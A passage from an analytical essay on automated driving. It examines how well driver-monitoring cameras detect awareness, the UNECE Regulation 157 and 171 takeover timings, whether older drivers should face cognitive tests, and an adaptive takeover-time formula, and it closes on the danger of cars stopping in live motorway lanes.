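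A camera can show that a driver is looking at a stopped car, but not that the driver has realised it is stationary. In the Philadelphia crash, the monitoring system recorded the driver looking ahead for the full five seconds before the collision. UNECE acknowledges in the introduction to Regulation 171 that monitoring systems cannot currently assess cognitive disengagement directly. ETSC makes the same point in its objection to hands-off driving.

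Drowsiness and distraction are states of the driver, whereas situation awareness is knowledge of a particular scene. Wu and colleagues obscure this difference by treating "driver-state detection" as another name for detecting awareness. A driver reading a novel at Level 3 may be wide awake but know nothing about the traffic, and one looking out of the windscreen may know about the car ahead but not the one behind.

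A car could measure awareness more closely by comparing the driver's glances with what its sensors have detected. If a van is approaching in the next lane and the driver has not looked at the mirror on that side since the takeover request, the driver probably does not know about the van, and the car could highlight the mirror. This would be more useful than a general attentiveness score, although a glance at the mirror would not prove that the driver had judged the van's speed.

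Even simple monitoring would be valuable if it worked reliably, because a driver who has been asleep for a minute is in much greater danger than one who has failed to check a mirror. In September 2026, after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep, a US congressman asked the federal road safety agency whether the company's monitoring works (Popa, 2026, *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*). The 43 cases do not show how often the system fails, because nobody knows how many sleeping drivers it woke.

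Level 3 rules also allow some delay. Under Regulation 157, the car must treat a driver as unavailable unless at least two signs, such as blinking or a deliberate movement, have confirmed availability in the last 30 seconds. It then warns the driver for up to 15 seconds before issuing a takeover request, and waits at least ten more seconds before it begins to stop. A driver who fell asleep just after the last check could therefore sleep for 55 seconds before the car began to stop. This delay is tolerable at Level 3 because the car is doing all the driving, but it would not be at Level 2.

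### Should drivers have to pass a cognitive test?

Yan, Wang and He argue from their study of working memory that older drivers need cognitive tests for their licences even with automation. There are reasonable arguments for this. An ordinary driving test examines manual driving, so it does not show whether someone can take over from automation after ten minutes of reading. The Macquarie University experiment suggests that drivers may also judge their own ability poorly. A short test of memory or attention would be cheap, and might prompt some people to get advice before they crash.

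The main argument against using the tests is that they don't predict takeover failure well enough. If 5 percent of drivers would fail a takeover, about seven of every eight drivers the French model flags would take over safely.

A second test could reduce these false alarms. Suppose, as another invented example, that everyone flagged by the French model then took a practical takeover test, which 80 percent of the unsafe drivers and 20 percent of the safe ones failed. Of every 1,000 drivers, 24 unsafe and 39 safe ones would fail both tests, which is a much better ratio. However, 26 of the 50 unsafe drivers would pass one of the tests, and the 39 safe drivers would still lose something important for no benefit.

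People who lose their licence may no longer be able to get to work, the shops or a doctor, especially where there are few buses. Losing only the right to use Level 3 would be less serious, but it would send drivers back to manual driving, which for some may be more dangerous than using the automation. The relevant comparison is between the same person's risk with and without the feature, and a working memory test doesn't measure either.

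Testing only people above a certain age would also be hard to justify. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, some older drivers took over as quickly as younger ones. Younger people look away from the road more when they can choose what to do, and a cognitive test measures ability rather than choices. Such a test could not have revealed that one driver would drink before driving, or that another would spend most of his last five seconds before a crash looking at a screen.

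Regulation 171 includes a fairer kind of restriction, based on behaviour rather than age or test scores. If ignoring the warnings makes the car begin an automatic stop more than once, the system must become unavailable. Drivers can avoid this by watching the road, and the restriction is lenient because it ends when the car is next started.

Training is easier to justify than screening, because it could help many drivers without excluding anyone. UNECE notes the need to ensure that drivers know how to use Level 2 systems, and mentions both better education and reassessment. Manufacturers must provide free, understandable information about what a system can do, but UNECE admits that it cannot guarantee anyone will read this information. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international motoring federation, also promises to educate drivers about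 the limits of automation. Information alone is unlikely to be enough, since drivers need practice in looking for hazards as well as in taking the wheel quickly.

### Adapting to the driver or designing for everyone

A car could give slower drivers more time instead of giving everyone the same. In the system proposed by Mostafavi and colleagues, the car stores past takeovers with details such as the driver's age, gender, personality and trust in automation, the non-driving task and the traffic. When a new takeover begins, it finds similar cases, picks the one with the best performance and uses the same time budget. If the new takeover then goes badly, it changes the budget:

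new budget = old budget + (this driver's takeover time − takeover time in the earlier case).

Suppose the old budget was seven seconds and the earlier takeover time was three. A driver who now takes five seconds will get nine seconds next time, which makes sense. But a driver who grabs the wheel after two seconds and brakes much too hard will get only six. The formula shortens the budget after a fast response, even though this driver probably needed longer to look. Mostafavi and colleagues are still testing the system, and they could correct this by adding takeover quality to the formula.

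More basically, the car often cannot choose the time budget for a takeover. If it detects an obstacle six seconds away, it cannot give an older driver ten seconds without slowing down. It can adjust the timing of a request to the driver before a motorway exit, but it could just as easily give everyone the longer time.

It looks more useful for a car to adapt to what the driver is doing than to who the driver is. In the pooled analysis of 129 studies, using a handheld device lengthened takeover time far more than being older did. A car that detected a phone in the driver's hand could give an earlier first warning or start slowing down sooner. This approach would not require guessing anything from the driver's age, and it would still work when someone else borrowed the car.

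When a driver still responds late, safety depends largely on where the car stops. Popa describes two fatal crashes in October 2025 in which Teslas with driver assistance switched on had stopped in live motorway lanes, where other vehicles hit them. Tesla redacted the reasons for the stops, which may have been unrelated to the drivers' responses, but the crashes show how dangerous it is to stop in a live lane. Regulation 157 allows Level 3 systems to drive faster than 60 km/h only if they can change lanes during a minimum risk manoeuvre, which gives them a chance of reaching the hard shoulder.
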